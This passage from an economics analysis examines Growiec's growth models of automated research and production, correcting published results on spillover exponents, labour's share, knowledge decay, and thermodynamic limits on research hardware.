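This is Jones's equation with λ = 1 (no duplication of effort) and j = θ. If θ is below 1, long-run growth therefore depends on population growth, as in Jones (1995), and fades if the population is constant. If θ = 1, the equation becomes Romer's, and knowledge grows at the constant rate m·R.

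Growiec's algebra matches Jones's, but the interpretation differs. Jones's researchers contribute mainly thought. In Growiec's version, knowledge improves thought without limit, and research slows because researchers can do only so much of the physical work of experiments. A range of 0 to 1 for θ can look like a standard assumption because it covers the models of Jones and Romer when research uses no machines and its physical work is the bottleneck. When human thought is the bottleneck, the same range corresponds to Jones exponents from 1 to 2.

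Growiec's summary table gives m·R as the growth rate of output when θ = 1 and neither sector is fully automated, but this is correct only if m·R is no larger than G. Machines cannot grow faster than G, so if m·R is larger, hardware becomes scarce in production and output grows only at G.

### Two errors in the published results

The summary table also contains two larger errors, which Growiec repeated in the 2025 slides. According to the table, output grows at the capital-driven rate if research is fully automated, even if production is not. The table gives this result both with and without machines for the physical tasks of research, but it does not hold in general in either case.

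Take research with machines and θ = 0, Growiec's own baseline. Computers do all the thinking in research, so software is abundant there and hardware is the bottleneck:

dA/dt → m·K

Growth of knowledge at a constant rate g then requires A/K = m/g. Knowledge grows in step with machines, not faster. Production still relies on human thought, so its software input grows only as fast as A, and never becomes abundant relative to machines. The growth rate is the solution of:

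g = v · F(1, s·m/g) − d

Since s·m/g is finite, output per machine stays below b, and g stays below G. Automating research still raises the long-run growth rate, because knowledge grows faster at any ratio of knowledge to machines than it would with human researchers, but growth does not reach the capital-driven rate. The published result is correct only if θ is above zero, and in that case the economy would reach the same rate without automating research.

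With this correction and the results for negative θ, the long-run growth of output when research uses machines is as follows:

| Fully automated | θ below 0 | θ = 0 | θ between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and research | G | G | G |
| Production only | G | G | G |
| Research only | Fades to zero | Below G, but higher than with neither automated | G |
| Neither | Fades to zero | Below G | G |

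The same steps give the entry for automated research with θ below 0. The ratio of machines to knowledge settles at a constant, so m·A^θ·K is again a constant times A^(1+θ). Automated research starts from a higher level of productivity, but its growth also fades.

The other error concerns research where computers do the thinking but only people do the physical work. The software input in research is now A·u·K instead of A·s, but the hardware input is still R. Extra software therefore does not raise the ceiling, and the equation tends to the same limit as with human thinkers:

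dA/dt → m · R · A^θ

For θ below 1, knowledge grows only as a power of time, with exponent 1/(1−θ), so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If θ = 0.5, for example, knowledge eventually grows with the square of time. Because production needs human thought, output can never exceed a fixed multiple of A when s is constant, however many machines society builds. Output therefore cannot grow exponentially, and the capital-driven rate in the table is wrong for every θ below 1. At θ = 1, output grows at the smaller of m·R and G, as it would if people did the thinking in research.

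## What growth follows if knowledge improves only the software input?

If machines can do all the thinking, output grows at the capital-driven rate G for any value of φ. If people remain essential in both production and research, exponential growth lasts only when φ is at least 1, and its rate stays below G. The six scenarios in *Industry 4.0?* cover these two cases but not a third, in which machines do all the thinking in research but not in production. In that case, a φ of zero is enough for exponential growth.

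The production and investment equations are the same as in the previous section, Y = F(K, A·s) and dK/dt = v·Y − d·K. Only the research equation changes, to the software-only form:

dA/dt = Φ(K, A^φ·s) − ω·A

The last term is knowledge decay, the loss of a share ω (omega) of society's knowledge stock each year. Growiec gives three reasons why this might happen. Societies have sometimes lost scientific knowledge, as after the fall of the Roman Empire. New findings make old ones obsolete. A growing stock of knowledge may also become harder for a human brain to search.

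As before, b is the most output and m the most new knowledge that one machine can yield with unlimited software, and q is the most new knowledge that one unit of software can yield with unlimited hardware. The software input s is constant if people remain essential and equals u·K if computers can do all the thinking.

### Full automation

Suppose that computers do all the thinking in both sectors. As with a neutral spillover, output then grows at G. The research equation becomes:

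dA/dt = K · Φ(1, A^φ·u) − ω·A

If φ is positive, A^φ rises without limit and research approaches its hardware ceiling, m·K. The ratio of knowledge to machines settles at m/(G + ω), so knowledge grows at the same rate as machines, G. A larger φ cannot raise this rate in the long run because hardware already limits research. Decay (ω) lowers the ratio but not the growth rate. Knowledge also grows at G when φ = 0, but its level is lower because more knowledge no longer makes the software used in research more effective.

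If φ is negative, earlier discoveries make thinking in research less productive. Software becomes the scarce input in laboratories even though the number of computers grows as fast as the number of other machines:

dA/dt → q · A^φ · u · K − ω·A

Knowledge then grows at G/(1−φ), by the same steps as with a neutral spillover. With φ = −2, the value that corresponds to Jones's estimate for the US economy, it grows a third as fast as machines. At this value, more knowledge makes later research less productive, but it still raises output per machine, by ever smaller amounts. Growiec's statement that research then makes a negative contribution to growth is therefore true only of its effect on later research.

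Labour's share of income falls to zero for every value of φ, because software in production grows faster than hardware. In the 2025 slides, Growiec describes income shifting first from people to digital software, and later from digital software to physical computers and robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) has the same end point, with physical capital's share tending to one and the shares of human thought and AI both tending to zero.

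Labour's share can fall without wages falling, so wages need a separate calculation. *Industry 4.0?* warns of unemployment unless people would work for any wage. In the simplest version of the framework, where people and machines add up within each input, the wage for thinking falls towards zero. Better methods raise what a person can work out in an hour, but they also make thinking so abundant that its price falls proportionally more. With a constant-elasticity function and an elasticity of 0.83, each tenfold increase in knowledge eventually lowers this wage by 37 percent. The wage for physical work instead approaches ζ·b, because a person's muscles still do the work of ζ machines and each machine yields b. Labour's share still falls to zero, because output grows without limit and the wage does not.

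The exponent φ affects how long the shift in income takes. At an elasticity of 0.83, the ratio of software income to hardware income falls at one fifth of the growth rate of knowledge. If G were 20 percent a year, the ratio would halve about every 17 years with a positive φ, and about every 52 years with φ = −2.

### Partial automation with φ of 1 or more

Now suppose that people must do some of the thinking in both sectors, so that s is constant. If knowledge and machines grow at the same rate and φ is above 1, the software input in research, A^φ·s, grows faster than the machines that researchers work with. Research hardware becomes the bottleneck, and new knowledge approaches m·K. With x again standing for the ratio of knowledge to machines:

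growth rate of A = m/x − ω

growth rate of K = v·F(1, x·s) − d

As when θ = 0, the economy moves towards the one value of x at which the two rates are equal. The dual engine that Growiec described in 2022 then keeps knowledge, machines and output growing at a common rate below G. A positive neutral spillover would eventually raise growth to G.

Neither equation contains φ, so an economy with φ = 3 ends up growing no faster than one with φ = 1.1, although it may reach that growth rate much sooner. The number of researchers does not appear either, because s in the second equation is the thinking people do in production. Hiring more scientists would bring new knowledge closer to its ceiling of m·K but would not raise the ceiling.

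The printed formula for this growth rate in *Industry 4.0?* contains an error. It multiplies the number of research machines by b_N, which Growiec defines as the most new knowledge that a unit of software can yield (q in the notation here). By those definitions, the factor should be b_K, the most that a unit of hardware can yield (m here). The surrounding text correctly identifies research capital as the bottleneck, so this looks like a misprint and not a mistake in the argument. The error would matter in calculations, because with the values Growiec chose to fit US data, the hardware ceiling is about 60 times the reference level of output, as in the previous section, while the software ceiling is only 18 times.

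At φ = 1, the software input in research grows exactly as fast as machines, so both inputs limit research. The first equation becomes:

growth rate of A = Φ(1/x, s) − ω

Except for decay, this case is the same as θ = 0 in the previous section. The number of researchers now matters, and the long-run growth rate is lower than when φ is above 1, because software never becomes abundant in laboratories. The rate jumps as φ passes 1. The jump has little practical meaning when φ is 1.01, as was true when θ was just above zero.

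The equations do not guarantee that growth in these two cases outruns knowledge decay, although Growiec says it always does. At some ratio of knowledge to machines, saving only replaces worn-out machines. Growth is positive only if research at that ratio creates knowledge faster than decay destroys it. When φ is above 1, a society that starts with too little knowledge, or loses too much of it, also keeps losing more. This is because the growth rate of knowledge cannot exceed q·s·A^(φ−1) − ω, which is negative if A is small enough. At the very low rate of decay that Growiec considers realistic today, neither exception seems important.

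With x constant, hardware and software receive constant shares of the income from production. Labour's share settles between zero and one, and wages grow as fast as output. In laboratories, hardware is the scarce input if φ is above 1, so researchers receive a shrinking share of research spending even though no machine can replace them.

### Partial automation with φ below 1

With φ below 1, knowledge does not improve researchers fast enough to keep up with the equipment. Thought becomes the bottleneck in research. If there is no decay, the research equation approaches:

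dA/dt → q · s · A^φ

This is Jones's equation with a constant number of researchers. In the long run, the stock of knowledge becomes proportional to t^(1/(1−φ)), and its percentage growth rate approaches 1/((1−φ)·t).

Groth and colleagues call growth "more-than-arithmetic" if the yearly increase keeps rising, as it does here for φ between 0 and 1. With a negative φ, growth is "less-than-arithmetic", since each year adds less than the one before, though the total still has no upper limit. They also fitted such curves to income per person in OECD countries after the Second World War. The ratio of the growth rate's percentage decline to the growth rate itself, which equals 1−φ in this model, ranged from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany. These figures would mean a φ of 0.83 and −0.43 if taken literally, which is unsafe because Germany was recovering from the war and started from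 growth of 12.4 percent in 1951. Groth and colleagues do not claim that the data favour fading growth over a gradual return to exponential growth.

*Industry 4.0?* gives the correct growth path for this case, but its result for labour's share holds only if machines never wear out. Growiec's formula for output assumes that machines become unlimited relative to software, so that output approaches its software ceiling and labour's share approaches one. With depreciation, machines cannot outrun software in this way. As the growth of knowledge fades, so does the growth of machines, and the investment equation then requires:

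v · F(1, x·s) = d

This fixes x at a positive number. The ratio of machines to knowledge settles at a constant, and part of the income from production still goes to hardware. Two of the models in Groth and colleagues show the same contrast. In one, output is already net of depreciation, and the number of machines per unit of output rises forever. In the other, machines wear out, and the number per unit of output settles at a constant while growth fades.

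For a constant-elasticity production function, one can calculate how much hardware keeps. Its share of income is (output per machine / b)^((1−ε)/ε), where ε is the elasticity of substitution. If machines grow at rate g, saving must pay for that growth and for replacements, so output per machine is (g + d)/v. The ceiling b is (G + d)/v. Therefore:

hardware's share = ((g + d)/(G + d))^((1−ε)/ε)

Under full automation, g equals G and hardware receives everything. If g falls to zero and there is no depreciation, hardware receives nothing, which is Growiec's result. With depreciation, it receives something in between. In an economy that starts with 2 percent growth, 5 percent depreciation and a labour share of 56 percent (the weight on software in the US calibration), labour's share rises to 69 percent once growth has faded if the elasticity is 0.5, but only to 59 percent if it is 0.83. Labour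 gains from the slowdown, but its share stays well below one. Growiec's statement is right for research on its own, where thought remains scarce and researchers' share of spending approaches one.

### Knowledge decay

If φ is below 1 and some knowledge decays each year, growth stops altogether. Researchers can add at most q·s·A^φ, while the loss is ω·A, which rises faster as knowledge accumulates. The stock can therefore never stay above the level where the two are equal:

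A = (q·s/ω)^(1/(1−φ))

Machines stop accumulating as well. Growiec correctly concludes that all income shares then settle between zero and one, which confirms the correction above. The same condition, v·F(1, x·s) = d, determines labour's share in production whether knowledge is constant or grows ever more slowly.

Growth may take a very long time to end. Suppose that φ = 0.5, that thought remains the bottleneck, and that researchers initially add 2 percent to the stock of knowledge each year. If 0.1 percent of knowledge decays each year, the stock levels off at 400 times its starting level. After 100 years it is 3.7 times that starting level, compared with 4 times without decay. After 1,000 years it is 72 times the starting level, compared with 121 times without decay. With φ = −2, the stock levels off at only 2.7 times its starting level.

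Growiec thinks that the actual rate of knowledge decay is close to zero and has been since printed books became common. Writing, printing and digital storage each made knowledge more durable. Digital storage also creates a new risk that someone will destroy or corrupt the records, but sensible backups can remove most of that risk.

Technology may also change φ. Growiec argues that digital libraries, search engines and research software have improved spillovers by helping scientists find connections between distant fields, which specialisation had hidden. Brain–machine interfaces might do the same. Physical limits, such as how many transistors fit on a chip, reduce spillovers within particular fields, but Growiec expects the net effect on φ to be positive. More computing power alone, such as from quantum computers, would not change φ.

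This argument does not fit easily into the model, which treats φ as a constant. It matters under partial automation, because a rise in φ from 0.9 to 1.1 would turn fading growth into lasting growth. But Growiec does not estimate φ, and better search tools could raise researchers' productivity once without changing how that productivity responds to further knowledge. The model would represent this as a higher s, and growth would still fade if φ were below 1.

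### Automating only one sector

Each of the six scenarios automates both production and research or neither. If instead computers do all the thinking in production but people remain essential in research, output per machine approaches b as knowledge accumulates, and growth reaches G. But if φ is below 1 and knowledge decays, the knowledge stock levels off at a finite size, so output per machine stops short of b and growth is still exponential but slower than G.

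The opposite case, with automated research and human thinking in production, is closer to what people usually mean by AI that does science. The software input in research is now A^φ·u·K, while production still relies on A·s with s constant. If φ is positive, software becomes abundant in laboratories and new knowledge approaches m·K:

growth rate of A → m/x − ω

growth rate of K = v·F(1, x·s) − d

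These equations are the same as those for partial automation with φ above 1. Computers make research software abundant here, as a strong spillover did in that case. The economy grows exponentially at the same rate in both cases if decay is not too fast. At φ = 0 growth is also exponential but slower, because research software grows only as fast as hardware and never becomes abundant.

The threshold for lasting exponential growth therefore falls from φ = 1 to φ = 0. The number of human researchers does not grow with the stock of machines, so knowledge alone has to raise the software input in research as fast as machines accumulate, which requires a φ of at least 1. Computers accumulate along with the other machines, so lasting exponential growth requires only that knowledge not make their cognitive work less effective.

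Below zero, it does make their thinking less effective, and growth fades. The ratio of machines to knowledge again settles at a constant, so the research equation becomes a constant times A^(1+φ), and knowledge grows in proportion to t^(−1/φ). Without decay, the long-run growth of knowledge when people are essential in production is:

| φ | People essential in research | Research fully automated |
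|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Exponential | Exponential, at the same rate |
| 1 | Exponential | Exponential, at a higher rate |
| 0.5 | t² | Exponential |
| 0 | t | Exponential |
| −1 | t^(1/2) | t |
| −2 | t^(1/3) | t^(1/2) |

Automating research affects long-run growth most when φ is at least 0 but below 1. The Jones exponent of 0.5 used in many examples gives a φ in this range if human thought is the current bottleneck. Jones's estimate of about −2 gives a φ outside it, and automated research then only slows the decline in growth. With φ = 1.5, automation has no effect on the long-run rate, because laboratories would run short of equipment even without it.

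As with θ = 0, the need for human thought in production keeps growth below G, and here it does so for every φ. Labour therefore keeps a constant share of the income from production, though the share is smaller than before if growth has become faster. Labour's share of the income from research falls to zero.

How far below G growth remains depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution. Take the same economy as before, growing at 2 percent with φ = 1 and a labour share of 56 percent, and suppose that research has the same production function and the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy. Without decay, the long-run results are:

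| Fully automated | Growth, elasticity 0.5 | Labour's share | Growth, elasticity 0.83 | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 56% | 2% | 56% |
| Research only | 3.3% | 48% | 15% | 46% |
| Production and research | 10.9% | 0% | about 420% | 0% |

The right-hand columns extend a function fitted to US data for 1968–2019 far beyond the range of those data. Even within the model, the 15 percent would take a long time to reach. At an elasticity of 0.83, research reaches half of its hardware ceiling only when the ratio of software to hardware is about 46,000 times its starting value. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 27 percent rise in that ratio is enough.

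Automating research alone raises growth by less than a factor of two if the elasticity is 0.5, but eventually by more than a factor of seven if it is 0.83. A slightly higher elasticity would bring the factor to ten. *The Economics of p(doom)* claims that growth can accelerate by a factor of ten or more only if machines can do everything in production, which fits the result at 0.5 but not the one slightly above 0.83.

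## How far apart are the predictions as research is automated?

In a simple numerical example, output eventually grows 10 percent a year with a positive neutral spillover and 5 percent with the matching software-only one, whether or not computers do the thinking in research. With a moderately negative spillover and automated research, growth fades under the neutral form but continues at 5 percent under the software-only form. If machines can also do all the thinking in production, both forms give 10 percent. These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic short and do not describe any real economy.

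### The example

Production and research use the same kind of function:

Production: Y = 0.6 · X·S/(X + S)

Research, before any neutral spillover: Φ = 0.1 · X·S/(X + S)

When one input is very abundant, X·S/(X + S) is close to the amount of the other input. One unit of hardware gives 0.5 with one unit of software and 0.99 with 99 units. A machine can therefore produce at most 0.6 units of output (b = 0.6) or 0.1 units of new knowledge (m = 0.1). The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, somewhat below the 0.7 to 0.8 that Growiec and colleagues estimate for US research, so bottlenecks are stricter here than their estimates imply.

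Society saves 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The capital-driven rate is then:

G = 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.10, or 10 percent a year

Knowledge does not decay, and all other constants are 1. Hardware is the stock of machines, K. The software input before knowledge improves it, s, equals 1 where people are essential and K in the long run where computers can do all the thinking.

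As before, the matching software-only exponent is φ = 1 + θ, so θ values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 correspond to φ values of 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

### Calculating the growth rates

The simplest case is θ = 0 (or φ = 1) with people essential in both sectors. With x again standing for the ratio of knowledge to machines:

growth rate of A = 0.1/(1 + x)

growth rate of K = 0.15·x/(1 + x) − 0.05

In the long run the two rates are equal. Setting them equal and multiplying by (1 + x) gives 0.1 = 0.15x − 0.05(1 + x), so x = 1.5. Knowledge, machines and output all grow at 0.1/2.5, or 4 percent a year.

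With φ = 1.5, knowledge makes researchers so productive that their equipment becomes the bottleneck. New knowledge approaches 0.1·K, which changes only the first equation:

growth rate of A = 0.1/x

Setting this equal to the growth rate of K gives x² − 1.5x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is x = 2, so the economy grows at 0.1/2, or 5 percent.

With the matching neutral spillover, θ = 0.5, no such balance exists. Knowledge grows faster than machines, output approaches 0.6·K, and machines and output both grow at 10 percent.

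Now let computers do all the thinking in research, but not in production, and make the spillover negative. With θ = −0.5, the neutral equation approaches:

dA/dt → 0.1 · A^(−0.5) · K

With φ = 0.5, the software-only equation is:

dA/dt = 0.1 · K · A^0.5/(1 + A^0.5) → 0.1 · K

The second limit again gives 5 percent, as it did above. In the first, the factor A^(−0.5) keeps shrinking. Since production still needs human thought, output cannot grow faster than knowledge for long, and growth slows toward zero throughout the economy. The ratio of machines to knowledge settles at 2, so the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.2·A^0.5, and knowledge grows only with the square of time.

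The same methods give the other entries. Each is the long-run growth rate of output:

| Fully automated | θ = 0.5, neutral | φ = 1.5, software-only | θ = 0 or φ = 1, either form | θ = −0.5, neutral | φ = 0.5, software-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 5% | 4% | Fades | Fades |
| Research only | 10% | 5% | 5% | Fades | 5% |
| Production and research | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

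### Why the order reverses

The bottom row is the same throughout because more knowledge adds almost nothing once output per machine is close to its ceiling of 0.6. The choice of spillover still affects how fast knowledge grows. Under the neutral form, knowledge grows 20 percent a year with θ = 0.5, 10 percent with θ = 0 and 6.7 percent with θ = −0.5. Under the software-only form, it grows 10 percent a year in all three cases.

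As long as production needs people, output cannot grow in the long run unless knowledge does. The two forms of spillover differ in how much knowledge a research machine can add. With a software-only spillover, a machine's maximum contribution stays at 0.1 units of new knowledge a year. A neutral spillover multiplies this maximum by A^θ. If θ is positive, each machine's contribution eventually exceeds any fixed amount. The neutral form is therefore more optimistic, but it requires gains in hardware efficiency that may not be physically possible.

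If θ is negative, the same factor lowers the neutral form's prediction relative to the software-only form's. If knowledge has increased a hundredfold and θ is −0.5, a research machine with unlimited software contributes 0.01 units a year under the neutral form and 0.1 under the software-only form. Under the software-only form, only the thinking has become less productive, and extra computers can make up for that. Under the neutral form, the equipment has also become less productive, and the unlimited thinking that automation supplies cannot reverse that loss.

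The two forms therefore also give different predictions of when automating research matters most. Under the software-only form, automation adds nothing to the long-run growth rate with φ = 1.5, one percentage point with φ = 1, and five points with φ = 0.5. Under the neutral form, it changes the long-run rate only when θ is exactly zero. With θ = −0.5, knowledge and output end up nine times as high as they would have been with human researchers, but growth still fades.

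The software-only form sustains growth only if the negative spillover is moderate. At φ = 0, growth after automating research is 3.7 percent, and at lower values of φ it fades under both forms. At Jones's estimate for the US economy (θ = −3 or φ = −2), knowledge grows with the square root of time under the software-only form and the cube root under the neutral form, so the software-only form still predicts faster growth.

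### The first fifty years

Long-run rates can be a poor guide to any period that people plan for. To compare the transitions, suppose that A = 1 and K = 2/3 at the start. Any power of 1 is 1, so the two forms agree at that moment, and without automation output grows at 4 percent in every case. Computers then become able to do the thinking in one or both sectors. People keep thinking alongside them, so s becomes 1 + K in those sectors. Solving the equations numerically gives output after 50 years as a multiple of its initial level:

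| Fully automated | θ = 0.5, neutral | φ = 1.5, software-only | θ = 0 or φ = 1, either form | θ = −0.5, neutral | φ = 0.5, software-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Research only | 25 | 11 | 10 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Production and research | 102 | 77 | 74 | 55 | 70 |

The order is the same as in the long run, and it now appears in every row, even those where the long-run rates are equal. In the bottom row, the economy with θ = 0.5 is almost three years ahead of its software-only counterpart after 50 years. It keeps this lead because both economies grow at about the same rate from then on. Where growth fades under both forms without automation, output is eventually 2.25 times as high with φ = 0.5 as with θ = −0.5.

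Still, differences within a column are often larger than differences between the two forms. Automating production as well as research multiplies output after 50 years by at least four in every column. Switching from one form to the other changes that output by a factor of about 2.3 at most.

Automating research can also raise growth only temporarily. With θ = −0.5, output growth rises from 4 to 4.3 percent as soon as computers take over the thinking in research, but it falls back below 4 percent within 13 years and is 3.2 percent after 50 years. With φ = 0.5, growth after 50 years is 4.5 percent and rising. Observers could hardly tell the two economies apart by measuring growth in the first few years after automation.

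The size of a positive θ does not affect the long-run growth rate, but it largely determines how long the economy takes to approach it. Without automation, if θ = 0.5, growth takes about 40 years to rise from 4 percent to 7 percent, halfway to the capital-driven rate. The same rise takes about 230 years if θ = 0.1 and about 2,300 years if θ = 0.01. The 10 percent entry is correct for all three values, but at θ = 0.1 the next case's 4 percent would be a better forecast for most of the following century.

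More detailed models also predict that growth will eventually become much faster but will take decades to do so. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates an economy in which output depends on many tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and automation spreads through these tasks as knowledge accumulates. In the version that matches the past record of US private business, growth per person eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at its initial 2 percent. For about 75 years, the path is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of the tasks forever, because the remaining human tasks hold output back even when machines do most of the others.

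The speed depends heavily on the calibration. Jones and Tonetti find that if machines in the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of research on algorithm quality and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Neither paper compares the two forms of spillover. But their results differ by far more than the entries in the second table do, so a forecast for the next few decades depends at least as much on bottlenecks and the pace of automation as on where knowledge enters the research equation.

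### A changing saving rate

*Industry 4.0?* and the 2025 slides both treat the saving rate as a constant, as the example does. The growth rates are sensitive to it:

| Saving rate | G, and θ = 0.5 without automation | φ = 1.5 without automation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 3.7% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 13% | 6.1% |

A constant saving rate is also harder to defend with a neutral spillover, which makes hardware the only scarce input and so raises the return to saving much more than a software-augmenting spillover does. At the start, an extra machine in production earns a return of about 17 percent a year after depreciation. In the long run, without automation, the return rises to 22 percent with a software-augmenting spillover (φ = 1.5) and to 55 percent with a neutral one (θ = 0.5). These returns are unrealistically high, but the contrast does not depend on the exact figures.

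Economic theory does not settle whether people would save more because saving pays better, or less because they can reach the same future income with smaller savings. Trammell and Korinek add that automation moves income between groups that save at different rates. Wage earners currently save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital, so a falling labour share could raise saving. In other models, retirees own most of the capital and prefer to spend it, so saving could fall.

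In the example, labour's share of the income from production starts at 40 percent and falls to 33 percent with φ = 1.5 and to zero with θ = 0.5. The gap between the neutral form's growth prediction and the software-only form's lower one therefore widens if owners of capital save more and narrows if they save less. A fall in the saving rate to 17 percent would reduce the neutral economy's growth to 5 percent.

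### Population growth

*Industry 4.0?* assumes that world population eventually stabilises, and Growiec's slides keep it constant from the start. Including permanent population growth changes the first table more than anything else it omits. Suppose population grows 1 percent a year forever, with a fixed share of people in research.

With φ = 1.5 and no automation, the 5 percent growth rate depended on a balance in production between machines and human thought. Population growth upsets this balance because the number of thinkers rises along with what each can achieve. Human thought slowly becomes abundant relative to machines, and output growth rises from 5 percent towards 10 percent. The same happens at φ = 1. Every entry of 4 or 5 percent in the table therefore becomes 10 percent, or about 9 percent per person. In the long run, the two forms no longer give different predictions for positive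 spillovers.

But the gap disappears very slowly. Growth reaches 7.5 percent, halfway between the two rates, only when the population is 3.75 times its original size. With the population growing 1 percent a year, that takes about 130 years. If the population stops growing before then, a gap remains.

The disagreement about negative spillovers grows instead. With population growth but no automation, growth per person in both columns holds steady at 2 percent rather than fading, as in Jones's formula with an exponent of 0.5. If computers then take over the thinking in research, growth per person rises towards 9 percent with φ = 0.5 but stays at 2 percent with θ = −0.5. A growing population makes up for the scarcity of thought in production, but under the neutral form research equipment keeps losing productivity.

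A similar difference appears at Jones's estimate of −2. While people do the research, both forms imply that long-run growth per person is one third of the population growth rate. Once research is automated, the fraction rises to one half under the software-only form but stays at one third under the neutral form, where automation would make the economy richer without changing its long-run growth rate. Trammell and Korinek also obtain an increase from one third to one half. They replace researchers with capital in Jones's equation and keep its exponent, which amounts to assuming that thought, now supplied by machines, remains the only bottleneck. Their result therefore agrees with the software-only form, although their equation has only one research input and they do not discuss the choice between the two forms.

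Population growth can matter even more when the economy is close to the threshold for explosive growth. In the version of Jones and Tonetti's model that reaches 19 percent, long-run growth per person is 19 times the population growth rate, which they set at 1 percent. It would be 9.5 percent if the population grew at 0.5 percent, and zero if the population were constant.

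## Can knowledge make research hardware more productive without limit?

Physical laws limit how much work or computation a machine can do with a given amount of energy, but not how much researchers can learn from that work, so thermodynamics alone cannot rule out a positive neutral spillover. The software-only form also requires a ceiling on the results from each unit of research hardware, even with unlimited software. A high ceiling may have little effect on growth. In the example economy with human thinkers, growth is 8.8 percent if research hardware can become at most ten times as efficient, compared with 10 percent in the neutral form and 5 percent in the software-only form.

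### The thermodynamic argument

A theory, a blueprint or a catalogue of facts is information, even when it describes a machine. Growiec and colleagues therefore treat all technological progress as an improvement in software. But a neutral spillover also multiplies research hardware by A^θ, as the identity for constant returns showed. *Industry 4.0?* interprets hardware improvements as gains in the energy efficiency of physical actions. Thermodynamics limits these gains, whereas A^θ grows without limit if θ is positive. Growiec concludes that the spillover should improve only software.

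For example, a crane needs at least 98,000 joules to lift a tonne by ten metres, however good it is. If it now uses four times that much, engineers can make it at most four times as efficient. Growiec and colleagues see no comparable limit on useful ideas. Some computing problems do need a minimum number of steps, which grows with the size of the problem, but they argue that this does not restrict ideas as a whole.

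For the physical limits, Growiec cites Beaudreau and Lightfoot's *The physical limits to economic growth by R&D funded innovation* (2015). They calculate upper bounds on growth from better energy efficiency, for individual energy sectors and for the world, and conclude that economies can grow faster only by using energy faster. This conclusion is broader than Growiec's and partly conflicts with it, because they object to models in which research can raise output without limit, while in Growiec's framework knowledge can improve software forever.

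The thermodynamic argument counts only against a positive θ. If θ is negative, research equipment becomes less productive as scientists use up the easy discoveries, and no physical law prevents that.

### The minimum energy cost of computing

For computers, the basic limit is Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

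E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary computing erases information all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the output does not show which of the three other possible pairs of inputs produced it.

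Actual chips use far more energy than this. A transistor that switched at the minimum would make too many errors, and a chip must also charge the wires between its transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient the current type of chip could become if designers optimised it fully. The central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction.

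The time left depends on the pace of improvement. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. The research group's overview page, Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, still gives a rate of roughly 40 percent a year in 2026. Continuing at that rate from the H100 gives:

| Limit | Possible gain over the H100 | Years to reach it |
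|---|---|---|
| Current type of chip, low estimate | 40 times | 11 |
| Current type of chip, central estimate | 207 times | 16 |
| Current type of chip, high estimate | 1,000 times | 21 |
| Landauer's principle | 50,000 times | 32 |

The last row assumes that a calculation erases one bit per transistor in a 16-bit multiplier, which Ho and colleagues estimate has about 4,800 transistors. Counting from 2023, chips of the current type would reach the central estimate around 2039. Progress could be faster. In a scenario from the chip maker AMD, reported by DataCenterNews, a watt delivers 20 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2024, a gain of about 65 percent a year, but this is the company's projection for its own products.

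*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) projected that the historical trend would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years, and identified reversible computing as a way around it. A reversible computer never erases information, so one can reconstruct the inputs of a step from its outputs. In principle, its energy use per step has no minimum, but it must run more slowly to save more energy, so a laboratory would need more computers to get its results in the same time. Reversible computing could therefore remove the limit on computation per joule, but not the limit on computation per machine.

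### Work per joule and work per machine

This distinction exposes a gap in the thermodynamic argument. The hardware input measures machines, not joules, and Growiec and colleagues assume that energy is cheap and plentiful enough never to limit production. A machine could then do more work by using more energy, even if there were a limit on its energy efficiency. The argument therefore also needs a limit on how much work a machine can do in a year.

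Speed may provide such a limit. Growiec and colleagues note that much of the productivity growth of the past two centuries came from faster vehicles and faster machine parts, and that industry has largely exhausted these gains. Computers also face limits on speed. At the H100's clock rate, light travels 16 centimetres per cycle, so engineers cannot make a much faster chip without packing its parts more tightly. But these are limits of particular technologies and do not follow from the general principle that physical work requires energy.

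Energy efficiency does matter if energy has a price. Ho and colleagues estimate that running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity, compared with $30,000 for the chip itself in 2023. If chips became free and electricity prices stayed the same, a fixed budget would buy 11 times as much computing. If chips also became 207 times as energy-efficient, it would buy about 2,300 times as much. Hardware productivity is limited in this case, but it could still improve greatly.

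### Experiments produce information

A better experiment can produce more knowledge from the same laboratory equipment, even if each operation uses as much energy as before. Suppose that one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus and that a machine can test a mixture of samples. Testing the samples one at a time could take 999 tests. A better method is to test a mixture of half the samples to find out which half contains the virus, then repeat the process with that half. This takes at most 10 tests, so the same machine can solve about 100 such problems in the time the first method could take to solve one.

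Growiec and colleagues reply that better-targeted physical action counts as an improvement in software, even if it comes from a more precise tool. The testing strategy is an instruction, so it clearly counts as software. The precise tool is a harder case, because this rule would attribute the benefit of a sharper microscope lens to software, although the laboratory has to buy a new microscope to get it. If every gain in precision counts as software, the claim that knowledge improves only software is partly true by definition.

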